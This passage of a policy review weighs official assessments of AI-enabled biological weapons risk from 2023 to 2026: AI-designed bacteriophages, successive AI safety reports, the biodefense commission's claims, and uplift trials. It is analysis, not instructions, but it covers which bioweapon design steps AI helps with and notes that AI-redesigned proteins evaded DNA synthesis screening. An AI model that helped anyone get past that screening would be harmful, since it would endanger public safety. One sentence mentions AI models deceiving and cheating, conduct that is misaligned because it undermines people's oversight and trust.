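Of the design tasks the National Academies assessed, the easiest was designing single molecules such as toxins. It found that available tools could already do this and that some of the designs might get past synthesis screening. AI is strongest at protein design because the data is good. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and researchers can measure a protein's shape directly. Even so, designers had trouble controlling several properties at once and needed laboratory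 tests to find out whether a design worked. The committee expected any harm to stay local because a toxin doesn't multiply, so the damage is limited by how much an attacker can make and deliver.

The committee was less definite about whether AI could make an existing pathogen more harmful. It thought that AI tools "may be capable of modeling very specific features" related to disease severity. The main obstacle was a lack of data on how viruses behave. A public database held more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured the behavior of only a small fraction of those variants. Traits are also hard to predict because they depend on many interacting genes, on the host and on evolution. The National Academies noted that older methods without AI could already predict some pathogen traits, so not every such prediction by an AI model counts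 as uplift.

The best evidence for this caution came from work on a harmless family of viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers have unusually good data on which human cells these viruses enter, but to change this reliably, they still had to generate many candidates with AI and narrow them down over several rounds of laboratory work. The same task should be harder for pathogens with poor data.

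The hardest task was designing a new virus that can copy itself. The committee found that no available tool could design one from scratch, and it knew of no suitable training data. It considered this the most serious capability AI could add, because such a virus could cause an epidemic or pandemic. A model would have to get the virus's structure, its effects on the body and its ability to spread right at once. Human viruses have had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to their hosts, and many tolerate few changes.

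The committee also used chaos theory to suggest that the evolution of new viruses might remain unpredictable even with the best AI. This argument is weaker than the one about data, because weather is chaotic too and forecasts for the next few days are still useful.

This ranking also favours defenders in one respect. Antibodies are proteins, so turning a computer design into an antibody treatment is closer to making a toxin than to making a virus. In early 2020, scientists took six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genome to publish the structure of its spike protein. The National Academies committee thought current tools could predict a similar structure within hours. Trials and manufacturing take much longer than design, but the committee's reasoning implies that AI will help people develop treatments before it helps anyone design a pandemic virus.

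### Findings that a laboratory can contradict

A single working example could refute the claim that no available tool can design a virus, because these findings are about the present. The committee also described what would change its judgments.

Rather than predict future capabilities, the committee recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which they would track new data and models and reassess the risk when either passed a threshold. It gave four examples but no dates or probabilities.

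| If this appears | Then the government should |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease | Evaluate whether AI models can predict or design severity |
| Good data linking virus genomes to the spread of outbreaks | Check for new AI models of transmissibility |
| Models that infer from sequences how pathogens spread and cause disease | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens worse |
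| Models that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" | Assess the risk of bioweapon development |

"Replication-competent" means able to copy itself inside a host cell. The committee also listed four capabilities to monitor: accurate prediction of how pathogens spread and cause disease, design of fully replicating infectious agents, designs that need almost no laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. The last two matter because much of the committee's reassurance depends on the difficulty of building and testing designs.

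The committee wanted the strategy to include thresholds but didn't propose any numbers, so "predictably" could mean that one design in twenty works or that nineteen in twenty do.

In its spring 2026 review, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools since its previous review that March. The most important test of the committee's findings came earlier, in autumn 2025.

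### The AI-designed viruses of September 2025

*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a preprint by scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported the first viable bacteriophage genomes designed by generative AI. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. OECD's *AI Designs First Functioning Viruses Capable of Infecting Bacteria* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, dates the news to 17 September 2025. The preprint's final version, by King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

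Researchers have long been able to make a virus from a known sequence, as The New York Times (2026) noted, but these sequences were new. The team used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Their template was a natural phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has about 5,400 DNA letters and 11 genes.

The models generated thousands of genomes. The team selected 302, managed to build 285 and found that 16 worked, a success rate of 5.6%. Nine of the 16 were exactly as designed. The other seven had acquired small changes, some of which they needed to survive. Counting only the nine, the success rate was 3.2%.

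The 16 phages were 93 to 99% similar to their closest natural relatives. At least one was less than 95% similar to any known phage, which makes it a new species under some definitions.

Designs closer to nature did better. Three of the five with up to 25 protein-altering mutations worked, compared with two of the 14 with 50 to 75. King and colleagues calculated that hardly any genomes with this many random mutations would have survived, so the models had evidently learned something about what keeps a phage working. It is less clear how much they improved on simpler methods, because random mutation is an easy baseline to beat. A review of the preprint on PREreview praised the laboratory work but criticised the lack of explicit baselines.

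These phages are far simpler than a virus that could cause a pandemic. The COVID-19 virus's genome is more than five times as long, although some human viruses have genomes about as short as a small phage's. More importantly, a phage has to get into one kind of bacterium, multiply and burst out, while a virus that spreads among people must infect the right cells in a body, cope with an immune system and reach the next person. It is also much easier to find out whether a phage works, because the bacteria stop growing within hours, whereas no comparable test in a dish can show whether a virus would spread through a population.

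The developers of Evo 2 had also left viruses that infect animals, plants and humans out of its training data, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called this safeguard commendable but thought others could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easy that would be.

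### Whether the report was overtaken within six months

A reader who accepted the committee's summary in March 2025 would not have expected AI to design 16 working viruses by September. Those viruses infect bacteria, but the summary makes no exception for such viruses. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, said the study "proves AI can create viable, non-natural viruses". He added that nobody had yet used the method to make human pathogens.

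The finding may even have been wrong when the committee published it. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), a survey of models that the committee had commissioned as an appendix, already included Evo 1, the model that produced 12 of the 16 working phages. Brian Hie, who wrote the survey, later led the virus study. The committee was therefore judging a tool whose full abilities nobody had yet demonstrated. But the team had to adapt the Evo models and write new software before the models produced anything useful, so it is debatable whether the capability was "available" in March. Any claim about what current AI can't do may be wrong for the same reason, because people often discover a model's abilities long after its release.

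The case for the committee's conclusion depends heavily on wording. The committee described de novo design as working without an existing example, but King and colleagues had one, and they contrast their approach with "fully de novo sequence generation". The committee's task, according to the National Academies, concerned threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. Its formal conclusion covers only agents with that potential, which excludes a phage that infects a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. *From prompts to genomes*, an article on AI and genome design, also distinguishes between continuing a sequence plausibly and designing one to a specification. Designing a pathogen with chosen traits would require the latter.

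The experiment also supports what the committee said about testing. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, told the Science Media Centre that he thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because scientists must test each designed genome in the laboratory and few work. His argument is good, but the low success rate is the weaker part of it, because one success in 18 (5.6%) is workable when tests are quick and safe, as they are with phages. For human viruses, the difficulty of testing is a much stronger barrier than the success rate.

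The committee was somewhat inconsistent about this barrier. It wrote that AI models' capabilities do not affect the bottleneck in physical production, but also that AI can cut laboratory testing to "a potentially manageable number" of designs. The phage study supports the second statement, since the team narrowed thousands of candidates to 302 before building any.

The formal conclusion about pandemic agents therefore still stands. The broader sentence in the summary no longer holds for viruses in general, though no one has shown it to be false for viruses that infect people.

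The result counted more heavily against the committee's reasoning about data. The committee had argued that sequences alone were probably not enough to train a model to design viral pathogens, because the model would also need data on the traits each sequence produces. The phage team made working viruses without a large collection of such data. The committee may still be right about disease and transmission in people, which are much more complicated than infecting a bacterium. But it had called data the leading indicator of new capabilities, and anyone watching for the two kinds of dataset it listed would have had no warning of this result.

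The fourth item on the list was more useful. A 5.6% success rate hardly counts as "predictably", but the committee asked only for a risk assessment in response, not a ban. The preprint was reason enough to begin that assessment, because an unnecessary one would do little harm compared with a late one.

It is unclear how soon the rest of the condition might be met. Berke, an expert quoted by Scientific American, asked whether early signs of virus design would lead to full capability "in a year, in six months?" and said experts don't have a good sense of how fast that capability is developing.

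## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The National Academies committee assessed what AI could design only once, and a laboratory result complicated its answer within six months. The International AI Safety Report repeats its assessment to keep up with fast change, with five published between May 2024 and February 2026. Its passages on biology never give a date or probability for an AI-assisted attack, so the series is more an alternative to projections than a set of them.

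The UK wrote its forecast to 2025 for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired the report from the start. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel for the first edition. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and a team of independent writers decide what goes in. They don't recommend policies. The number of contributing experts grew from 75 in 2024 to more than 100 in 2026.

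### The biological passage in each edition

| Edition | Judgment | What the writers called uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | No "clear current threat" | Whether models help an attacker more than the internet does, and whether the next models will |
| January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | Practical use to novices, and the effect on real weapons work |
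| October 2025 (update) | AI "could soon assist users" to develop biological weapons | Most of it: the evidence is "limited and contested" |
| February 2026 | Developers could not exclude that some models would "meaningfully assist novices" | How far material barriers still hold attackers back |

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) had few studies to draw on. Those that compared chatbots with the internet gave mixed results, and none tested practical laboratory work. The methods were also immature. Researchers had not agreed on how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The report's reassuring judgment in May 2024 was therefore partly due to limited evidence, as well as to the limited capabilities of the models.

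Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was much firmer, largely because of OpenAI's tests of one model, o1. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. But OpenAI hadn't tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance.

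That edition was out of date when it appeared. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced early results for o3, which would later outperform most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Bengio added a note admitting that until recently he had thought one of the results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

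By autumn 2025 the team had concluded that a yearly report was too slow, and it began to publish short updates between reports. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), included two new kinds of evidence on biology: the virology result, and decisions by three leading companies to release models with extra safeguards. The second, published on 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

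The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models matched or exceeded experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but it called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. One study, by Anthropic, found substantial uplift. Earlier studies found little or none, but they had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund another study of novices but had not yet reported the results.

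### What "could not exclude" means

The 2026 report bases its key judgment on the actions of three companies. OpenAI applied its safeguards for highly capable models to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as a precaution, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the safeguards were needed. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning.

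None of the companies said that its model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. A company might say that it "could not exclude" serious help to novices either because its model was capable or because its tests were poor. It could also truthfully use the phrase whether it thought the chance of such help was 5% or 60%.

The decisions are still some evidence of the danger, because safeguards cost money and irritate legitimate customers, including biologists, and three competitors accepted these drawbacks within a few months. The 2024 interim report contained no evidence of this kind. However, the companies may also have been reacting to each other, or to the risk to their reputations if something went wrong, so their decisions are not three independent measurements of the danger.

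### Why the biological passages have no dates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does include some forecasts. It cites one from a Forecasting Research Institute study, which gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of a set of hard mathematics problems by 2030. It also presents four scenarios for that year, developed with the OECD, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match people at most mental work. It calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. The October 2025 update, by Bengio and colleagues, repeats a UK forecast that AI will "almost certainly" make hacking more effective by 2027, but its discussion of biology a few paragraphs earlier says only "could soon".

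The International AI Safety Report never explains the difference directly, but other passages suggest several reasons. Researchers can't reliably predict when a model will gain a particular ability, and some abilities appear suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. According to the report, even perfect forecasts of test scores would leave the real-world effects highly uncertain. This uncertainty is greater in biology than in hacking, where AI companies can observe criminals using their systems.

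Forecasting harm is also difficult because it requires predicting how people will respond. Bengio noted in the interim report that experts often disagree about the risks because they expect different efforts to limit them. If a forecast of an attack in 2028 led governments to prevent the attack, the forecast would turn out wrong.

Experts also disagree widely about timing. The report comes closest to a timetable in its January 2025 edition, where Bengio reported that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

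The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes the evidence available by a cut-off date and lists what is missing, then repeats this in later releases, rather than predicting when threats will emerge. Bengio called the October update a "timely, evidence-based snapshot" in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. This approach suits the report's "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may adopt useless measures and one that waits for proof may wait too long.

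Repeated snapshots help with the first half of the dilemma more than the second, because they let a government drop or adjust a measure when new evidence comes in. But new rules on DNA synthesis can take years to write and enforce, so a government that needs them in 2028 has to decide before any snapshot can show that they are necessary. That decision still requires a forecast, which the International AI Safety Report leaves to the reader.

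### What changed between editions

The most important change between the May 2024 and February 2026 editions is that the burden of proof reversed. In May 2024, nobody had good evidence that chatbots helped novices in the laboratory, and Bengio described the absence of a clear threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still had no large study of novices in a laboratory to draw on, but it treated that gap as a reason for caution because developers could no longer show that their models were safe.

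The International AI Safety Report also changed its wording on physical barriers. In January 2025 it stated as fact that real attempts to develop such weapons "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". A year later it attributed this view to "some experts" and said it was difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrained attackers. It didn't point out the change or cite a failure of those barriers. The change may only reflect more careful wording, but the report no longer states the earlier claim as fact.

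In May 2024 the report left open whether future models would be able to troubleshoot laboratory work, but by October 2025 it could cite the virology test. Whether such advice lets a beginner complete the work was an open question in 2024 and remained one in 2026. Testing a model's knowledge takes only a set of questions, so it is faster than testing people, which takes laboratories, volunteers and months. Alarming evidence will therefore tend to come first from tests of knowledge, whatever the true danger is.

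Comparing single verbs can mislead. The change from AI "lowering some barriers" in January 2025 to "could soon assist" in October more likely reflects different drafters' word choices than a weaker assessment. Bengio and colleagues had stronger evidence by October, and their summary of the October update said AI was already "uplifting" biological threats.

The interim report covered biology but not chemical weapons, and treated biological design tools mainly as narrow AI, which was outside its scope. The January 2025 report added chemical weapons and counted tools such as AlphaFold as general-purpose AI, because people had adapted them to many tasks. Some of the increase in concern between the two editions may therefore reflect the wider scope.

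Commentators have sometimes gone further than the report. On the day the 2026 edition came out, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia contributor, called the year's change "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". That is a fair description of what models know and can design, but no one has shown a similar shift in what novices can do. Bengio's remark at the launch that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year" is also easy to misapply, because the new abilities he had in mind included deception and cheating by AI models, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

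### Gaps in the evidence and recorded dissent

In January 2025 Bengio acknowledged that the report's writers couldn't see three kinds of evidence that governments and companies keep confidential: information about malicious actors, the technical problems that hold those actors back, and some safety tests of AI models. The second is probably the most serious gap, because an estimate of how much a chatbot helps attackers depends on which steps they fail at, and outsiders have to guess. Bengio told policymakers that they would have to combine the public assessment with classified research, which most readers can't do.

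The public studies are hard to combine as well. Some count any member of the public as a novice, while others require a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and an "expert" may have a new doctorate or decades of experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies publish their results in varying detail or not at all. Most evaluators also test one tool at a time, whereas an attacker could use several. The report leaves open whether such tests overstate or understate the risk.

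Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Bengio excluded private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, though the report still cited company research. From January 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. The companies' test results matter more than their role as reviewers. OpenAI's own tests supplied most of the new evidence on language models in January 2025, and Anthropic's supplied the strongest uplift result in 2026. The references mark company sources with an asterisk, which is helpful but no substitute for independent trials.

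Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the panel, recorded the only formal objection in the interim report. He thought its tone was "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would pay less attention if they concluded the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights assessments and the social effects of AI. His criticism of the tone was aimed at the whole report, and it doesn't fit the passage on biology well, which was one of the more reassuring ones.

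The contents lists of the two later full editions have no section for differing views, but in January 2025 the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The 2026 edition has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of Bengio.

The United States had a representative on the panel in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the 29 countries listed for 2026, and the 2026 report gives no reason. The panel only advises, so the biological passage might have been the same with an American member. But the US government holds much of the relevant classified information, and most leading developers are American, so the country's absence makes it harder to present the series as a view shaped by all the main governments.

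Some outside researchers had gone further than Bengio's team by then. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Bengio's team wrote "could soon" in the same year. They differ partly over whether written help counts as guidance.

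### The 2026 edition ten months later

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was a year old by December 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 paper, still relies on it, citing it alongside a preliminary report that a United Nations scientific panel published on 1 July 2026.

Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the trend continued, they expected agents to complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. By December 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well ahead of that trend. Scores on knowledge tests had also been rising quickly before the edition came out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields,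 they reported a best score of about 26% in August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models released in early 2024.

Neither measure is specific to biology, and the biological tests in the 2026 edition can't show a similar jump because models had already reached the expert baseline. Still, it would be odd if models had improved this much at software but not at helping with laboratory problems. The edition's account of what models know is best read as a minimum, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the models behind its key judgment, are no longer near the frontier.

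The report's doubts about the physical steps have held up better, since faster software doesn't by itself provide materials or laboratory skill. Whether those doubts are still justified depends on the results of trials with human participants, and any published in 2026 came too late for the report to use.

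## The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". The Commission expressed far fewer doubts than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed five months earlier. It gave no date for any future threat and cited no source for most of its claims about the present threat.

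### A private body with public influence

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, unlike the biotechnology commission, isn't part of the government. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes it as a privately funded body set up in 2014 to assess American biodefense and recommend changes. The commission said in 2021 that universities, foundations and industry supported it. Its founding chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator who died in 2024, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Ridge now leads it with Donna Shalala, a former health secretary. The commission became part of the Atlantic Council in September 2025.

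The commission has unusually good access to people in power. It had held 33 public meetings by spring 2024, and senators, governors and senior officials have spoken at them. In February 2023 its director, Asha George, submitted its 2021 report *Biodefense in Crisis* as her written statement to a House hearing. The commission says that Congress and several presidents have adopted many of its recommendations, but complains that they ignored too many before COVID-19.

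### AI as a tool for defence in 2021

In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the commission proposed spending about $10 billion a year on fifteen technology priorities, from vaccines prepared in advance to better protective equipment. It thought this could end the era of pandemic threats by 2030.

AI wasn't one of the fifteen. It came up mainly as an aid to two of them: software could search medical bulletins and social media for early signs of an outbreak, and machine learning could help tell engineered DNA from natural DNA and trace who made it. The commission warned that advances in biotechnology were making it easier to produce biological weapons, but didn't say the same of AI.

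The commission probably knew the argument when it wrote its 2021 report. John T. O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson had published an article in 2020 on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, and the commission cited the article in 2024 and 2026. A John T. O'Brien was on the commission's staff when it wrote the 2021 report, and the commission thanked a Cassidy Nelson for her help. They are presumably the same people. The commission may have thought the risk too distant in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

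### The 2024 blueprint

The commission released *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) on 7 May 2024, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). It contains 36 recommendations, and the tenth is about AI.

By then the commission said it was "now possible to use openly available AI and large language models" to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons. Few other official bodies would have agreed. The biotechnology commission's staff had concluded in January that language models didn't significantly increase the risk, and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, also published in May, found no clear current threat.

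The commission's example doesn't support its claim. Researchers had changed a setting in a drug-discovery model, which then produced compounds for existing and new chemical weapons, but the model was not a language model and the compounds were not pathogens. The commission also said that AI can help at every step of engineering an organism, citing a four-year-old article by O'Brien and Nelson, though it added that AI helped less with building and testing than with design.

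The blueprint's main projection about AI is that attackers "may soon" be able to design, build and test a pathogen in a way that is "completely hands-off, in silico". The projection has no probability or date. "In silico" means on a computer, but a pathogen has to be built physically, so the commission presumably meant that an attacker could have robots in a cloud laboratory build it. The biotechnology commission's critics had raised a similar worry in April. In 2026 the biodefense commission called for monitoring of cloud laboratories but didn't say whether such hands-off work had become possible.

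The blueprint opens with a fictional congressional hearing, at which the chair describes the release of an engineered virus on 4 July 2025 that has killed at least 280,000 Americans. AI plays no part in the story. The chair blames poor intelligence, slow detection and a lack of stockpiled medicines. The blueprint as a whole also shows that the commission was much more worried in 2024 about weak defences than about chatbots.

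Its recommendation on AI was also modest. It called for Congress to have an existing interagency committee identify the risks, update a framework for assessing them every year, and write a strategy for reducing them, including possible rules to restrict dangerous biological research in language models. This was sensible because a yearly assessment might have supplied the evidence that the blueprint lacked.

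### The June 2026 meeting

The commission returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 with a day of panels in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) gives the agenda and an initial list of speakers. Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Justin Taylor of Anthropic were to discuss the results of safety tests and how their companies' safeguards worked. A second panel, on attackers, included Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and John Parachini, a defence researcher at RAND. The other panels covered defences beyond DNA screening and the computing and automation behind AI models. Jonas Sandbrink, whose 2023 paper distinguished the risks of language models from those of design tools, was on the last panel with Lala Qadir of Microsoft.

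The panel on attackers was to examine "how AI changes our adversaries' calculus", which presupposes that AI does change it. Speakers could still have challenged this premise, with some grounds. A 2023 RAND experiment had found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with a language model and plans they wrote with only the internet, although the models of 2026 were far more capable.

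The organisers didn't livestream the meeting but promised to release a recording. In its later update, the commission didn't quote any speakers or attribute any claims to them, so readers can't tell from the update whether the panels agreed or whether anyone doubted that AI improves an attacker's chances.

The co-chairs commented afterwards in HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. George sits on the outlet's editorial board, so the coverage isn't independent. Ridge said that AI "is changing the biological threat calculus" for governments and other attackers. Shalala said, more cautiously, that without investment and clear policy, AI "could benefit the attacker before it benefits the defender". Unlike Ridge's remark, hers is about the future, but it concerns only who benefits first and includes no date.

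### The claims of the July update

On 7 July 2026 the commission published *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, which announced a short addition to its 2021 programme. The addition, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, made AI the sixteenth technology priority and the first added since 2021. Its main claims about the threat are all in the present or past tense.

| Claim | Source given | What the commission left out |
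|---|---|---|
| AI systems "compress timelines" for developing capabilities that once took years | None | How long the same work takes now |
| Language models give "meaningful technical guidance" across the process of engineering a pathogen | None | What counts as meaningful, and whether it is enough for laboratory work |
| People with modest scientific backgrounds write much stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they have a leading AI model | None | Which trials, how many people took part and whether the plans would have worked |
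| AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs miss them | A 2025 paper in *Science* | Whether the companies have since improved their screening |
| The United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate these risks | O'Brien and Nelson's 2020 article and the June meeting | How much it spends |

Claims about the present should be easier to check than claims about what "may soon" happen. But "compress" would be accurate even if the time saved were only one week in five years. "Meaningful" is equally vague, although "across" suggests that the guidance covers laboratory work as well as design.

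The commission's claim about language models also changed little, even though the models improved greatly. In 2024 it wrote that people could now use these models to help develop biological weapons, and in 2026 it wrote that the models "can now" guide the work. The "now" of 2026 therefore doesn't show that the commission had just seen something new. More likely, its 2024 claim went beyond the evidence available at the time, and later evidence has partly supported it.

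The commission could have supported the claim better. The virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed most experts is good evidence that models can give useful advice on laboratory problems. But the commission cited the test elsewhere, in a sentence calling for "repeatable uplift trials measured against meaningful baselines", although the test is a set of questions and not an uplift trial.

### Tracing the uncited trials

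The update's only evidence about what people can do with AI is its sentence on controlled trials, which has no endnote. The commission most likely relied on Anthropic, whose *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a "bioweapons acquisition plan". Some had only the internet, and those who also had the company's Claude model scored much higher. The commission used nearly the same phrase for the plans, and its phrase "modest scientific backgrounds" resembles "basic STEM backgrounds", which Anthropic used to describe the people it was concerned about.

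A survey of seven AI companies suggests the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial at Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people, and none at the other six companies. But the survey dates from July 2025, so the commission may have had a newer study in mind.

The rest of the commission's sentence is confusing. The commission wrote that "that gap closed across successive model generations in mere months", but the only gap it had mentioned was between people with a leading model and people without one. If that gap had closed, AI would no longer be giving anyone an advantage. The commission probably meant another result in Anthropic's article, that Claude went from scoring below leading experts on the virology test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. That result compares a model with experts, so it doesn't show that novices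 caught up with anyone.

The commission defined uplift as the measurable increase in a person's "ability to cause biological harm" with AI's help. By that definition, the trials didn't measure uplift, because graders scored documents. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all work, and AI reduces the fatal mistakes from six to two. The plan with two mistakes deserves a much higher grade, but an attacker who followed either version as written would fail. Even someone with a perfect plan would have to obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory.

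Anthropic called text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for the real world and reported that a small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift. It also described AI-enabled biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk. The commission repeated the alarming result without these qualifications.

The trials could also understate the danger, because a real attacker could work for longer than two days and go back to the chatbot each time a step failed. A written plan can't show how much that would help, which is a good reason to run longer trials in laboratories, but not to treat the plan as a working capability.

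### Where the other sources come from

The update's seven endnotes cite ten sources. Three are OpenAI web pages, one published on the day of the June meeting. A fourth is an open letter supporting mandatory DNA screening, which the commission lists under the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft researchers led a fifth, the *Science* paper on screening. The commission cited nothing by Anthropic, although its most striking evidence probably came from that company.

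The other five also come from closely connected sources. Two are the commission's own 2021 report and its June meeting, and Nelson wrote or co-wrote another two. The last is the virology test from SecureBio, an organisation that Esvelt co-founded.

The claims may still be true. AI companies know their models better than anyone, and the *Science* paper went through peer review. The commission cited two of OpenAI's pages to support a promise about defence, and none to support its warnings about attackers. The promise was that AI models built for biology can do tasks such as sorting surveillance data "faster and at lower cost than any prior method". Both pages are OpenAI's announcements about its own product, GPT-Rosalind. A government deciding what to buy would want an independent comparison.

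### What the commission wants done

The commission asked for investment in six areas. Several, such as better disease surveillance and forensic tools, would be worth having even if the commission is wrong about AI and attackers. The case for secure centres to test AI models, and for ways to trace AI-generated sequences, depends much more on the threat being real. The commission gave no cost for any of the six and didn't rank them, so its update is little help to a government that can afford only some of them.

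By 2026, the Commission was also pushing less for regulation. In 2024 it wrote that the country "urgently" needed new regulatory policies for AI and the life sciences. In 2026 it noted that no federal rule required developers to test their models for biological risk before release, but it didn't ask Congress to write one. It asked instead for funding and for cooperation between government and industry.

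In 2021 the commission thought that the United States could end pandemic threats by 2030. In 2024 it wrote that the country and its partners could eliminate pandemics in ten years if they carried out the same programme, which would mean 2034. The 2026 update gives no new date.

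## What was measured and observed between 2023 and 2026

The biodefense commission mentioned controlled trials without naming a source. Those trials are part of a public record that barely existed in 2023. Language models have since outscored specialists on written biology tests, and people using them write much better plans than people with only the internet. The one large trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect, possibly none, but it used models from mid-2025.

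### What the models know

Much of the alarm stems from the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025, on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts. The test has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. The experts averaged about 22%, and o3 scored about 44%. The experts could use the internet, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that they answered questions in their own specialties, so unfamiliar topics don't explain their lower scores.

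The model that beat nearly all the specialists was still wrong more than half the time. A virologist has a fair chance of noticing a bad answer, but a beginner may spend a week acting on it. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS took the result to mean that widely available models can give expert-level advice on virology. That is fair for the questions on the test, but specialists wrote them in their own vocabulary, and a beginner wouldn't know to ask most of them.

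The UK government's AI Security Institute has followed the same trend for longer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. On its set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models were well below that in 2022, passed it at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. The gap was wider on biology questions about failed experiments, where experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

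Models took longer to give good advice from photographs, which matter because a novice often can't describe a problem but can take a picture of it. Until 2025, the models' answers to questions about such pictures were far worse than a doctoral student's. In mid-2025, a model beat the experts on these questions too.

The institute keeps its questions secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how hard or relevant they are. It also uses language models to grade the answers, and says that checking those graders is still a significant part of its work. But it thinks it may underestimate what the models can do at their best. It also found that models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to put them together correctly.

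### Plans and protocols on paper

Two studies from early 2024 shaped that year's reassuring statements. One, a RAND experiment, found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Scores were slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

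OpenAI avoided that problem by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group the model as well. The model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. If the pattern was real, the model helped experts more than students, the opposite of what most official warnings assume.

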